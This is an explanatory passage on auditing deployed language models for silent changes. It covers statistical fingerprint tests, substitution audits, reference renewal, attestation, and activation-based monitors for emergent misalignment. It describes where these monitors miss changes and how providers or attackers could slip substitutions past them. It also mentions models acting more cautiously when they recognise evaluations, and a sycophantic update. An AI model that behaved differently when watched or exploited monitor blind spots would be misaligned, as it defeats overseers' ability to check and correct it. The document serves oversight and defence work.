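Dividing by e^ε reduces the payoff of every bet. If the true distance is no more than ε, the average factor is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which never exceeds 1, so the gambler can't expect to profit. The chance of ever raising a false alarm therefore stays below α. A distance larger than ε will eventually trigger an alarm if the network learns to recognise the difference.

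The tax also delays the detection of changes that exceed the tolerance. If the true distance is 0.08 and we ignore variation between prompts, the money would reach 20 after about 39 prompts with no tolerance and about 111 with a tolerance of 0.05. With a tolerance of 0.08 or more, the tester could not expect an alarm.

Richter and colleagues first ran the test with no tolerance. They fine-tuned versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma on unsafe answers to remove their safety training, and saved ten checkpoints of each. Even for the checkpoints closest to the original Llama 3, the test detected the change within 2,000 prompts in almost 80% of runs. It raised false alarms in fewer than 5% of runs on unchanged models. A standard test repeated after every batch raised false alarms in two of 24 runs (8.3%) for each of two of the three models. With so few runs, this is weak evidence that the standard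 test did worse.

Richter and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3 on five sets of harmless tasks, and toxicity rose in every case. The most toxic version, trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, was further from the original than a version that someone else had deliberately trained to refuse less. When the researchers set the tolerance at 0.0038, the distance produced by changing the sampling settings, the test detected all five versions every time. As they raised the tolerance towards each version's true distance from the original, the detection rate fell towards zero.

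For translation, they set the tolerance at the distance caused by adding worked examples to the prompt. For Llama 3 8B this was 0.0072, and the test nearly always distinguished that model from Aya-23-8B, a better translator, within 100 prompts. For Llama 3 70B it was 0.0604, and the test failed to distinguish the model from Aya-23-35B in any of ten runs of up to 600 prompts, although Aya's average translation score was 55% higher. A customer using that tolerance could have received another developer's model without any alarm.

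Choosing ε is also difficult because the distance is hard to measure. For some of the toxic versions, the estimate kept rising as Richter and colleagues added data and was still rising when they ran out of prompts. A tolerance based on a small sample may therefore be stricter than the tester intended. The test also needs an answer from both the old and the new model to every new prompt, so a customer without access to the old weights would have to collect many of the old model's answers while it was still available.

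### Many honest ways to serve one model

*API-TAIL*, an auditing method that TokenRhythm Technologies published in October 2026, uses a list of legitimate ways to serve a model instead of a maximum distance. It counts an endpoint as unchanged if its answers fit any configuration on the list. There are 16 to 19 configurations, depending on the model and the type of request. They vary the temperature, the cut-offs for unlikely tokens, the precision of the weights, the system prompt and the penalties that some providers apply to repeated words.

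The method targets providers that send only some requests to a cheaper model. An auditor who holds the published weights can calculate how unlikely each returned answer is under the claimed model by adding up the negative logarithms of its token probabilities. The auditor then subtracts the total expected for the model's own answers and divides by the standard deviation. If the expected total is 20 with a standard deviation of 4, an answer with a total of 34 scores 3.5.

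An honest provider's settings tend to shift the scores of all answers together. The auditor removes most of this shift by finding the temperature at which the scores centre on zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. To set the threshold for this count, the designers simulated 2,000 honest audits for each configuration and found the count that 95% of them did not exceed. The threshold is the highest of these counts, and it ranged from 5 to 8 answers in an audit of 200, depending on the model and the type of request.

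The designers checked the method on 26 ordinary endpoints that served Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B under the advertised name. The false-alarm rate was 0.4% or less at 22 of them and no higher than 6.9% at the rest. When a substitute answered a tenth of 200 requests, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute, model and request type. The designers also adapted Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test of Zhu and colleagues to tolerate the same configurations. In audits of short answers, neither test ever detected the main substitutes when they answered a tenth of the requests.

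API-TAIL is designed as a single audit, so false alarms accumulate when it is repeated. Daily audits would raise about 25 false alarms a year for the worst endpoint and one or two for most of the others. API-TAIL does not use e-values.

The list of configurations determines which differences can occur without triggering an alarm. When the designers removed repetition penalties from the list, the false-alarm rate for short answers from the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose from 3.5% to 26.9%, because that endpoint seems to apply such a penalty. Including the penalties solved this problem, but each added configuration can raise the threshold that a real substitution must exceed to be detected.

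The method is most likely to miss small changes, which a cost-cutting provider might prefer. When one provider's version of Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed model, handled a tenth of the requests, the method detected it in 33% of audits with short answers and 69% with long ones. With long answers, it almost never detected the version on the developer's own platform, even when that version handled 100 of the 400 requests. Endpoints that used 4-bit weights also passed nearly every audit with short answers.

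Like LLMmap, API-TAIL may not alert a customer when the configuration they tested changes. For example, a new repetition penalty could break software that expects the model to repeat a fixed phrase, but the endpoint would still pass.

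## Renewing the reference fingerprint

Every test described so far compares new answers with a reference, which goes out of date when the model changes for legitimate reasons. If the tester never replaces the reference, every check will eventually raise an alarm, but a tester who replaces it too readily may accept a series of small changes that add up to a very different model.

### Four policies

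The simplest policy is to keep the first reference and compare every later fingerprint with it. A tester can instead compare adjacent periods, as Chauvin and colleagues did when they tracked log-probabilities, or record a new reference after each alarm, as the Stability Monitor of Leshin and colleagues does. A tester with access to a trusted copy of the model, such as its published weights or the developer's own endpoint, can also collect new reference answers at every check.

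These policies give very different results when a model drifts slowly. In an invented example, a model's answers move in one direction by 0.1 standard deviations a week, where the standard deviation is the normal variation between single fingerprints. The tester averages 28 independent fingerprints a week and raises an alarm when the average is more than 1 standard deviation from the reference. Averaging reduces the noise in the difference between two weekly averages to about 0.27 standard deviations, so an unchanged model would almost never cause an alarm. The table shows the effect of the drift without this noise.

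| Policy | First alarm | Alarms in 52 weeks | Distance in week 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first reference | Week 11 | 42 | 5.2 |
| Compare adjacent weeks | Never | 0 | 0.1 |
| Re-enrol after each alarm | Week 11 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Fresh answers from an unchanged copy | Week 11 | 42 | 5.2 |

Comparing adjacent weeks never reveals the drift, even though the model ends the year 5.2 standard deviations from where it started. A stricter limit would not help, because at a limit of 0.1, noise alone would raise an alarm for an unchanged model in about 71% of weeks.

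Re-enrolling after each alarm shows that the model is changing, but it divides the drift into four changes of 1.1. Someone who judged each one too small to matter would have accepted a total change of 4.4. Adding up the recorded distances does not reliably give the total, because a distance has no direction. Four changes of 1.1 could also have cancelled out and left the model where it began.

The first reference shows the full drift, but from week 11 it triggers an alarm every week. If the provider replaced the model in week 30, that week's alarm would look like the earlier ones unless the tester also noticed a jump in the distance. Fresh answers from a trusted copy have the same drawback, and they reveal the drift only if the copy stays the same, which is true of published weights but may not be true of a developer's endpoint. If a reseller passes requests on to a drifting endpoint, and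 the tester uses that endpoint as the reference, the distance stays at zero. Using a trusted copy is therefore better for checking a reseller than for checking a developer.

The example is a good argument for keeping both the original reference and a recent one, and comparing every new fingerprint with each:

| Distance from the recent reference | Distance from the original | Likely explanation |
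|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | No important change |
| Small | Large | Slow drift, or an earlier change that the tester has already accepted |
| Large | Large | A new change |
| Large | Small | A return to the original version |

The last row would have been useful in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update to GPT-4o. A tester who had re-enrolled during the update would have received a second alarm when the old version returned, and only the original reference would have shown that the tested model was back. The second comparison needs no extra requests, because the tester can use the same new answers for both comparisons. But it adds another chance of a false alarm, so a tester who wants to keep the overall rate below 5% should run each test at 2.5%.

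### Evidence from biometrics

Systems that recognise people by their face, signature or typing have a similar problem, because people change after their template, the biometric equivalent of a reference fingerprint, is stored. Galbally, Martinez-Diaz and Fierrez (2013), in *Aging in Biometrics*, followed the signatures of 29 people through six sessions over 15 months and compared them with templates from the first session. The equal error rate rose in all three recognition systems, from 3.2% to 27.8% in the worst and from zero to 0.5% in the best. Match scores fell on average, and their variance grew by about 45%. Most of the rise in the worst system's error rate coincided with a switch from one data collection campaign to another, so ageing may not explain all of it.

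Newer templates improved all three systems. In two of them, a template made from four recent signatures worked better than one made from four old and four recent signatures. The third system needs more data to build its templates, and it did better with the mixture. The study probably overestimates the benefit of renewal, because the recent signatures came from the same session as the test signatures.

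Faces seem to need renewal less often. For *Longitudinal Study of Facial Biometrics at the BEZ*, Schulz, Funk and colleagues (2025) photographed volunteers under controlled conditions at a German test centre for more than two and a half years. With one commercial program, the average similarity to the enrolment photograph was 0.009 lower in the first year and 0.016 lower in the third, on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores varied more between individual days than over the whole period, and no two photographs of the same person scored below the threshold the researchers considered realistic. They still recommend periodic re-enrolment, because the decline would eventually matter if it continued.

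Automatic renewal is riskier than renewal under supervision. Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues (2020), in *Are Adaptive Face Recognition Systems still Necessary?*, used series of daily photographs of 46 people, some covering up to twelve years. Their system started with five photographs of each person and added every later one that it accepted as genuine. Its equal error rate was 2.70%, compared with 2.54% without updating. That difference is small relative to the variation between batches, but the updates brought no benefit. The system had also accepted photographs of other people, and these made up a growing share of its templates. When the system kept only the five photographs closest to the centre of each person's collection, the error rate fell to 0.62%.

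A monitor that added every accepted fingerprint to its reference would have the same weakness. If a substitute model passed one check, its answers would become part of the reference used to judge later answers.

An attacker can also exploit automatic renewal. *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) describes an attack in which each new sample is similar enough for the system to accept, but together the samples move the template towards the attacker. When the attacker knew which recognition network the system used, the attack succeeded within ten attempts in over 70% of cases. The system's ordinary error rates hardly changed, so its owner would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

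The defence checks whether successive updates move the template in the same direction. It detected over 99% of attacks after two samples, with equal error rates between 7% and 14%. Some mistakes were unavoidable, because a new beard or pair of glasses also changes a face in a consistent direction.

A tester could apply the same check to successive reference fingerprints. Suppose the share of "yes" answers rises by 3 percentage points on one probe and 4 on another at one renewal, and by 4 and 3 at the next. The cosine of the angle between these changes is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3)/(5 × 5), or 0.96, so they have almost the same direction. If the first share had instead risen by 4 points at the second renewal and the other had fallen by 3, the cosine would be zero. A run of high cosines is a sign of one-way drift. Noise alone is unlikely to produce such a run, because successive changes share the middle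 reference, and an error in it pushes them in opposite directions. The provider may not have intended the drift, since training on user feedback can have the same effect.

Giot, Rosenberger and Dorizzi (2012), in *Hybrid Template Update System for Unimodal Biometric Systems*, tested keeping two references, using the typing rhythms of 51 people who each provided 400 samples over eight sessions. Averaging the scores from an unchanged original reference and a recent one worked no better overall than using the recent one alone. The best pair combined a recent reference with one that kept every accepted sample.

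This result is less discouraging for model testers, because their goal is different. Giot and colleagues wanted to recognise people whose typing had changed, and an outdated reference is little help with that. A model tester wants to know how much the model has changed, so the two distances should stay separate. When renewing a reference, a biometric system is right to follow changes in a person's signature, because the person is still the same. But a model with new weights may no longer deserve the trust its predecessor earned, so someone should decide whether to accept it before its fingerprint becomes the reference.

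### References with the same history

Even a recent reference can mislead if the tester recorded it in different circumstances. Testers usually send each probe in a new conversation, but many customers use models in long ones. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) asked nine models for random choices, such as a coin flip or a digit, after four turns of ordinary conversation. It compared the answers with references from new conversations, using a threshold that should have rejected about 5% of genuine sessions. The test rejected genuine Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 28% of sessions and genuine Gemma-3-27B in all of them. In new conversations, 94% of Gemma's random digits were 3, but after a long conversation 77% were 7.

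Model Equality Testing did worse. With references from new conversations, it rejected each of the nine genuine models at least 55% of the time. Fang and colleagues' factual questions were much more stable. A reduced version of their test, which kept their rule for setting the threshold, had a false-alarm rate of 3% after long conversations.

Conversation history can also make a substitute harder to detect, because a model that continues another model's conversation picks up some of that model's style. Tian considers a reseller that uses the advertised model for the first four turns and a cheaper one afterwards. A text classifier detected DeepSeek in place of Claude Sonnet 97% of the time when DeepSeek had written the whole conversation, but only 72% of the time after such a switch. When Claude Haiku replaced Sonnet, detection fell from 87% to 54%.

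Tian's solution, LINEUP, collects fresh references that share the conversation's history. For each turn tested, the tester sends the whole conversation so far to the developer's endpoint four times. A program then ranks the reseller's reply among the four reference answers by how closely each resembles the claimed model's usual writing. If one model wrote all five, the reseller's reply has a one-in-five chance of ranking lowest. A single turn is weak evidence, so LINEUP combines several turns.

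The program converts each rank into a number u between 0 and 1, using a random draw so that the values are spread evenly if the model is genuine. A low value means that the reply resembles the claimed model less than the references do. The program then adds up −2 ln u over the turns, a standard way of combining evidence known as Fisher's method. Over four turns, a genuine model's total averages 8 and exceeds 15.5 only 5% of the time. If the replies ranked lowest in every turn, the total would average about 21.

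Tian tested LINEUP on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. It raised false alarms in 5.6% of 160 genuine sessions and detected 81% of 240 sessions with a substitute, at a cost of about $0.45 per session for Sonnet. Two variants replaced the rank with the maximum mean discrepancy. The variant that compared embeddings detected every substitute, while the one that compared characters detected only 58%. False-alarm rates stayed between 5% and 8% throughout. The matched history seems to keep false alarms low, but detection still depends heavily on the choice of distance.

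The references must come from the same settings and roughly the same time as the replies. In an earlier run, Tian collected them two to four days late, and the test rejected 3 of 24 genuine sessions. He blames the delay, but that run also used a different reasoning setting. A test that falsely rejects 5% of genuine sessions would reject at least three of 24 about 12% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that references expire within days. Tian also advises rerunning an audit that spans a provider's update.

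LINEUP keeps no older reference, so it can't show whether the developer's own model has changed since a customer tested it. To detect such a change, a customer whose application involves long conversations could store several fixed conversations at enrolment, add the probes to the end of each, and send exactly the same text at later checks.

### What to store with a new reference

A stored fingerprint is of little use if nobody can tell which version of the model it describes. Ristea and Mavroudis compare how Git, a system for tracking versions of software, refers to those versions. A branch name moves to each newer version. A tag is supposed to stay in place, but its owner can move it. A commit hash is a code that Git calculates from the content, so it always refers to the same content. A dated model name is most like a tag, because customers rely on the provider to keep it fixed. Even if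 the weights stay the same, the system prompt, safety filters or hardware can change under the same name.

A tester therefore needs a fuller version record. Soto Valero (2026), in *Your Model Is a Dependency*, recommends borrowing two tools from software engineering: a lockfile, which records the exact version of each component, and a bill of materials, which lists all the components a system uses. For a fingerprint, the record should include the date, endpoint, account, settings, system prompt, available tools, exact probes and original text of the answers. If the tester stores only embeddings of the answers and the embedding model later changes, old and new fingerprints can't be compared.

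The record should also state which test results still apply. After re-enrolment the alarms stop, but the old report stays on file even though it describes a model the provider no longer serves. To keep anyone from relying on that report by mistake, the tester can link each result to the reference that was current at the time of the test. A result should carry over to a new reference only if someone repeats the test or explains why the result still holds.

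Some probes will need replacing because they are saturated, meaning all the relevant models now give the same answer. New probes can be cheap to make, as Fang and colleagues showed by generating 3,696 factual probes for six flagship models for $7.07. In September 2026 they made fresh sets for a larger group of models, and none of 28 checks against the correct model raised a false alarm, though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 10%. The method does not suit every model. Tian's version found 118 facts that Gemma repeated consistently, but only six for OLMo-3.1-32B, which is too few to use.

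A new probe set also needs a new threshold. If 6 of a model's 300 answers during calibration differ from the recorded ones, a rate of 2%, the rule of Fang and colleagues sets the upper limit for normal disagreement at nearly 5%, because calibration may have produced unusually few disagreements by chance.

If the tester replaces all the probes at once, the new reference can't be compared with the original, because the original model never answered the new probes and may no longer be available. The old and new sets should therefore overlap. At each renewal, the tester can run both sets on the current version, so that the old set connects it to earlier references and the new set to later ones. Replacing probes gradually is not enough by itself, because a tester who replaces ten of 40 at each renewal could have none of the original probes left after four renewals.

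A permanent core of probes avoids this. Requests for random choices are good candidates because they should not become saturated as models improve. But a small core is less reliable than a full set, as Bruckner found when he used fewer cells.

As a further precaution, the tester can collect answers to more probes than necessary at the first enrolment and keep the extra ones in reserve. When the working probes become saturated, the tester will have replacements that the original model has already answered. Bruckner's full set cost so little that a tester could afford to double it.

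Some of the reserve can also stay private. Public probes let other people repeat a check, but they let a provider prepare for it too. Ristea and Mavroudis recommend combining a public set with a private one that changes over time. If only the private probes show a change, the provider may have adapted to the public ones, or the private probes may be more sensitive. The tester should therefore first measure how much the results from each set vary when the model has not changed.

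### Proving which configuration ran

A behavioural fingerprint can show that a model is probably the same, but cryptographic attestation can provide much stronger evidence if the provider cooperates. In the arrangement Ristea and Mavroudis describe, the provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment (a protected area of a processor), which Cai and colleagues also recommended. When the model starts, the provider commits to particular weights and settings. The hardware issues a report that ties this configuration to a signing key, which the system uses to sign every answer. A customer can then verify which configuration produced an answer without seeing the weights.

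Attestation would reveal the slow drift in the invented example at the first update, because any change to the weights produces a different report. But a harmless change, such as a security fix in the serving software, would also produce a different report, even if every answer stayed the same.

The main obstacle is that the provider has to adopt suitable hardware and manage the keys, and Ristea and Mavroudis say the infrastructure to do this for AI at commercial scale does not yet exist. Customers also have to trust that the provider set the system up correctly, because a provider that controlled the whole attestation process could still deceive them.

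Zero-knowledge proofs replace the hardware's signature with a mathematical proof that a computation used a particular model, without revealing the model. They are still too slow for ordinary use. According to Chauvin and colleagues, a proof takes several minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters.

Attestation also doesn't show whether a changed model behaves acceptably. A provider could truthfully attest to a new version that no longer refuses dangerous requests. If Cursor released Composer checkpoints at its fastest pace and attested to each one, customers would receive about 34 reports a week, each identifying a version that no outsider had tested.

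The two methods work best together. An attestation report can serve as the version record for a reference fingerprint, and when the report changes, the fingerprint measures how much the answers changed. If the fingerprint changes but the report stays the same, the cause is probably something the report does not cover, such as stored memories, retrieved documents or server load.

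## Finding out what changed and deciding whether to re-evaluate

An alarm from one of these monitors shows that an endpoint's answers have changed, but not what the change means. A customer who chose the model because of an earlier test needs to know whether the results still hold. The customer can easily check some explanations by repeating the fingerprint on another day in case the serving stack had a temporary fault, looking for an announcement from the provider, and comparing the new fingerprint with those of other models on file. If none of this explains the alarm, the customer has to test the model's behaviour directly.

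### Targeted re-tests

A targeted re-test repeats the part of an earlier evaluation that a particular decision depends on. It works best if the tester kept the original prompts and answers, which allow a prompt-by-prompt comparison of outcomes. In an invented example, a model complied with 8 of 200 harmful requests before an alarm and 17 of the same 200 afterwards. Treated as two separate percentages, 4% and 8.5%, these results are about 1.9 standard errors apart, just short of significant at the 5% level.

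Suppose 15 of the requests had a different outcome the second time. The model newly complied with 12 and newly refused 3. If the model had not changed, a switch in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur 3.5% of the time. The paired comparison is more sensitive because it ignores the 185 requests whose outcome stayed the same.

A test with no failures is weaker evidence than it looks. A model that complies with 3% of harmful requests would still refuse 100 in a row about 5% of the time. A tester needs about 300 refusals in a row to show that the model probably complies with less than 1% of harmful requests.

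The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's example of CodeBot, the programming assistant that learns from its users, suggests what to re-test. CodeBot's evaluators had checked whether it would write malware, how much it could help exploit known vulnerabilities and whether its ordinary code was secure. CodeBot may have become more capable since then, so a re-test should include harder technical tasks. The tester should also answer each refusal with the objections that real users make, to check whether CodeBot now gives in more easily.

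Sending the same request in formal and in casual wording may show whether the model is more cautious when it recognises a test. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report from December 2026, reports that automated misalignment scores for recent Claude models fall from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for the larger Fable 5.2. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, cautioned that this apparent improvement is harder to interpret because the models are increasingly aware of evaluations.

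A low score on a capability re-test also needs checking, since the model may have changed only the format of its answers, as GPT-4 did in June 2023. A re-test can also miss changes outside its subject, such as those from Arnold and Lörch's medical fine-tuning. A tester can reduce this risk by adding a random sample of prompts from the rest of the original evaluation.

### Measurements inside the model

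Someone who has the weights of both versions can look for the change directly. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) introduced the Activation Difference Lens, a method for inferring what fine-tuning taught a model without seeing the training data. It uses activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each token of a text.

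The researchers ran the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and recorded the middle layer's activations at the first five tokens. They subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences over all the samples. To interpret this average difference, they inserted it into the model at the end of a simple prompt and noted which words the model predicted. They also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered everyday requests, which exaggerates whatever the fine-tuning taught.

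For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the predicted words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When the researchers amplified the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about high-growth stocks instead.

To measure how informative such clues are, the researchers gave them to an agent based on GPT-5. The agent could also send up to five prompts to both models before describing the purpose of the fine-tuning, and another model graded its description from 1 to 5. The test covered 33 altered models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, six had learned harmful advice, six played a word-guessing game, and one had learned to prefer cats.

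The agent identified at least the broad aim for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that had no internal clues but could send 50 prompts. It earned a grade of at least 4 for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent without clues. When given the clues but no prompts, the agent still identified the broad aim 82% of the time.

The method works well on these models partly because their training was narrow. When every example shares a theme, a model can reduce its training error by representing that theme constantly, even in unrelated text. Minder and colleagues tested this by replacing the part of each fine-tuned model's activations that represents the theme with the same part from the original model. The three models then predicted their training data less well, but two of them predicted ordinary web text better.

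Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the clues. Adding one part web text to ten parts training data weakened them substantially, and with equal parts no agent averaged a grade above 2. Broad fine-tuning of the kind that turns a raw model into a chatbot left little or no trace. A provider's routine update probably resembles this broad training more than it resembles narrow fine-tuning on a thousand cake recipes, so the absence of clues is poor evidence that an update was harmless. The method seems better suited to checking whether someone has fine-tuned an open model for an undisclosed specialised purpose.

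Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, instead look for changes in seven chosen traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, sycophancy, confidence and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that express it and five that contradict it, and combined each prompt with 30 questions. They then subtracted the average activation under the contradicting prompts from the average under the expressing prompts, and scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction d for that trait.

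They then ran 115 neutral prompts through every checkpoint during fine-tuning. The change in a trait at checkpoint k is

Δs = (hₖ − h₀) · d

where hₖ is the average activation at that checkpoint and h₀ the average before fine-tuning. The dot product measures how far the model has moved along the trait's direction. A separate statistical program for each model learned to predict, from the seven changes, what share of the model's answers to general questions would be misaligned. Nghiem and colleagues counted a checkpoint as dangerous if the measured share exceeded 6%.

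They trained these programs on fine-tuning runs with four data sets and tested them on runs with three others, using four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Of 468 test checkpoints, 217 were dangerous. The monitor missed four of them (1.8%) and raised five false alarms among the other 251 (2.0%), with an AUC of 0.989. A monitor based on seven unrelated traits, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, so the choice of traits matters. But the 468 checkpoints came from only 36 training runs, so the error rates are less certain than the number of checkpoints suggests.

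The monitor rarely gives advance warning. Of 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the behaviour crossed the 6% threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and later in four. Nghiem and colleagues therefore propose using it as a lightweight screening test to help developers decide when to run resource-intensive behavioural tests.

The monitor also needs recalibration when circumstances change. The four models had been fine-tuned with LoRA, and when Nghiem and colleagues trained all the weights instead, the monitor missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. On a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, it missed all of them. Recalibrating it on that model reduced this to 16.4%. It also failed on models that were misaligned at the start, and recalibration did not solve this. They did not test it on reinforcement learning, which Cursor uses to update Composer, so its value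 for products that learn from use is unknown.

### How the law treats modified models

Regulators already have to decide when a change makes an earlier approval obsolete, and the most developed example is medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. Congress explicitly authorized this in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for devices with AI in December 2024.

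The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make and how it will develop and test each one, and assesses their risks and benefits. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, the maker of a program that finds fractures in X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and release each version only if it reaches a stated accuracy on images held back for testing. A change outside the plan that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness generally needs a new application.

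This approach suits a product with one purpose and an agreed measure of success. Such a plan would be harder to write for a general-purpose model, because the manufacturer would have to foresee which abilities might change.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring. A system may keep learning after release without a new assessment if the provider specified and documented the changes in the initial assessment. An unplanned change that affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose is a "substantial modification" and requires a new assessment.

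Most of these duties do not yet apply. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. A high-risk system on the market by the relevant date generally falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A provider of such a system therefore has a reason to avoid changing it, or to argue that a change was minor.

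General-purpose models have separate rules, which have applied since August 2025. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification used more than a third of the original's training compute. If the original took 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the modification would need more than 2 × 10²⁵. Arnold and Lörch made a model give dangerous answers with 397 training steps, which would fall far below any such limit.

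The one-third rule is for deciding who is responsible for a modified model, not for detecting dangerous changes. When the original provider keeps training its model, the guidelines treat the result as the same model. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must keep assessing that risk throughout the model's life. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, some of them about outside evaluations and monitoring after release.

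California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Large developers must also publish a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a modification is substantial, so these companies largely determine for themselves when a modified model requires a new report.

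*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a deliberate bargain. Companies design their own risk management because they have most of the expertise, and public bodies get the power to verify what the companies report. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. According to the paper, one of the choices California still faces is how detailed company frameworks must be. A vague definition of "substantially modified" would leave an outsider little to verify.

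### Choosing a trigger

Training compute is an attractive trigger for re-evaluation because developers know it before they release a model, but it is useful only if more compute reliably means more capability. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws in several countries relied on this assumption just as companies were turning to other ways of improving models, such as letting them reason for longer before answering.

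Figures from Anthropic now support the warning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, though he still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, as relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). This makes it comparable with California's threshold, and many of these models would fall below it.

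McCandlish drew the same conclusion, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Anthropic had supported a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs as a starting point for SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for models from large developers. A lower threshold would cover more models for a while. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, a tenfold reduction in the threshold would offset about two years of progress.

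Even a well-chosen threshold would be a poor guide to when to repeat an evaluation, because a small round of fine-tuning hardly changes the total, and a new tool or a larger reasoning budget does not change it at all.

Kaplan's article also tests a related measure, pretraining loss, the error a model makes in predicting text before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed it as a basis for common limits on AI development. The table gives the pretraining loss of four OpenAI models (lower is better) and their scores on a capability index that Anthropic uses, as IT之家 reports them.

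| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, even though o3 was more capable. Kaplan also warns that developers could game a limit on loss, or rely more heavily on reinforcement learning to get around it. He prefers to combine several measures, including capability tests after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors based at the company.

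A trigger based on elapsed time is harder to game, and it works even when every detector has missed a change. But the right interval depends on how fast models change. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the logarithm of OpenAI's perplexity, a measure of pretraining loss, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the new rate, it falls as much in about 51 days as it previously did in a year.

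This calculation describes a series of new models, measured on OpenAI's own code, so it does not show how quickly the model behind one name changes. The faster rate is also based on less than a year of data. Still, the calculation is a reason not to copy an annual schedule from a slower period. OpenAI released and withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o within a week, so no realistic schedule would catch every change.

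The Oxford article proposes tying re-evaluation to the model's behaviour instead. A deployed model would have to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, and if it exceeded that distance, a new evaluation would start automatically. This is a natural use of a fingerprint, but nobody has established what distance separates harmless drift from dangerous drift.

A single distance may be unable to show whether a change is harmful. In the trait-space experiments, the direction of a model's change carried information about misalignment that the size of the change did not. Two fine-tuned versions of Llama had moved equally far along the main axis of change, yet one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. In a stricter comparison, Nghiem and colleagues trained four models on the same questions about extreme sports, with either safe or dangerous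 answers. For Llama, the safe training moved the model 72% as far as the dangerous training did. Across the four models, the dangerous training produced misaligned answers 7.4% to 26.4% of the time, and the safe training less than 0.5%.

A distance limit can still be useful if exceeding it leads only to a re-test. Suppose a re-test costs C and finds a share s of harmful changes, and an undetected harmful change would cost L. Re-testing is worthwhile when the probability of such a change is greater than

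C / (s × L)

With a re-test cost of $2,000, a detection rate of 80% and a potential loss of $200,000, that probability is 1.25%. An alarm can therefore justify a re-test even if the model is probably not dangerous. But re-testing gets expensive if the limit is so strict that every update exceeds it. At Composer's fastest pace of about 34 checkpoints a week, re-testing each one would cost about $67,000 a week.

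Measured capability is closer to what regulators care about, but using it as a trigger requires much of the testing the trigger is supposed to schedule. Running a small set of tests frequently can reduce the amount of testing needed. The scoring should give credit for partial progress, because all-or-nothing scores can rise too late to be useful. In the ten-step task described earlier, a trigger set at 85% success per step would fire when the model still finished the whole task only 20% of the time, well before a trigger set at 50% for the whole task. Capability tests also provide little evidence about what a model is willing to do, so a model whose abilities have not changed may still need a new safety test.

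The Oxford article makes three further proposals. One is that developers keep detailed logs of what a model learned after release, which would help investigators determine whether a harmful behaviour came from the original training or from later use. But investigators could not tell from a log of the data what effect the data had on the model.

Developers would also separate the parts of a model that hold safety behaviour from the parts that learn, but current models use the same weights for both. Freezing most of a network may offer little protection, since Arnold and Lörch made a model misaligned by changing only a small part of one layer.

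Finally, continuous certification would replace a single approval with permanent monitoring that lets regulators see a model's behaviour in real time. Every evaluation report would state how long its findings remain valid and which events would invalidate them sooner. According to the article, none of these proposals is fully developed.

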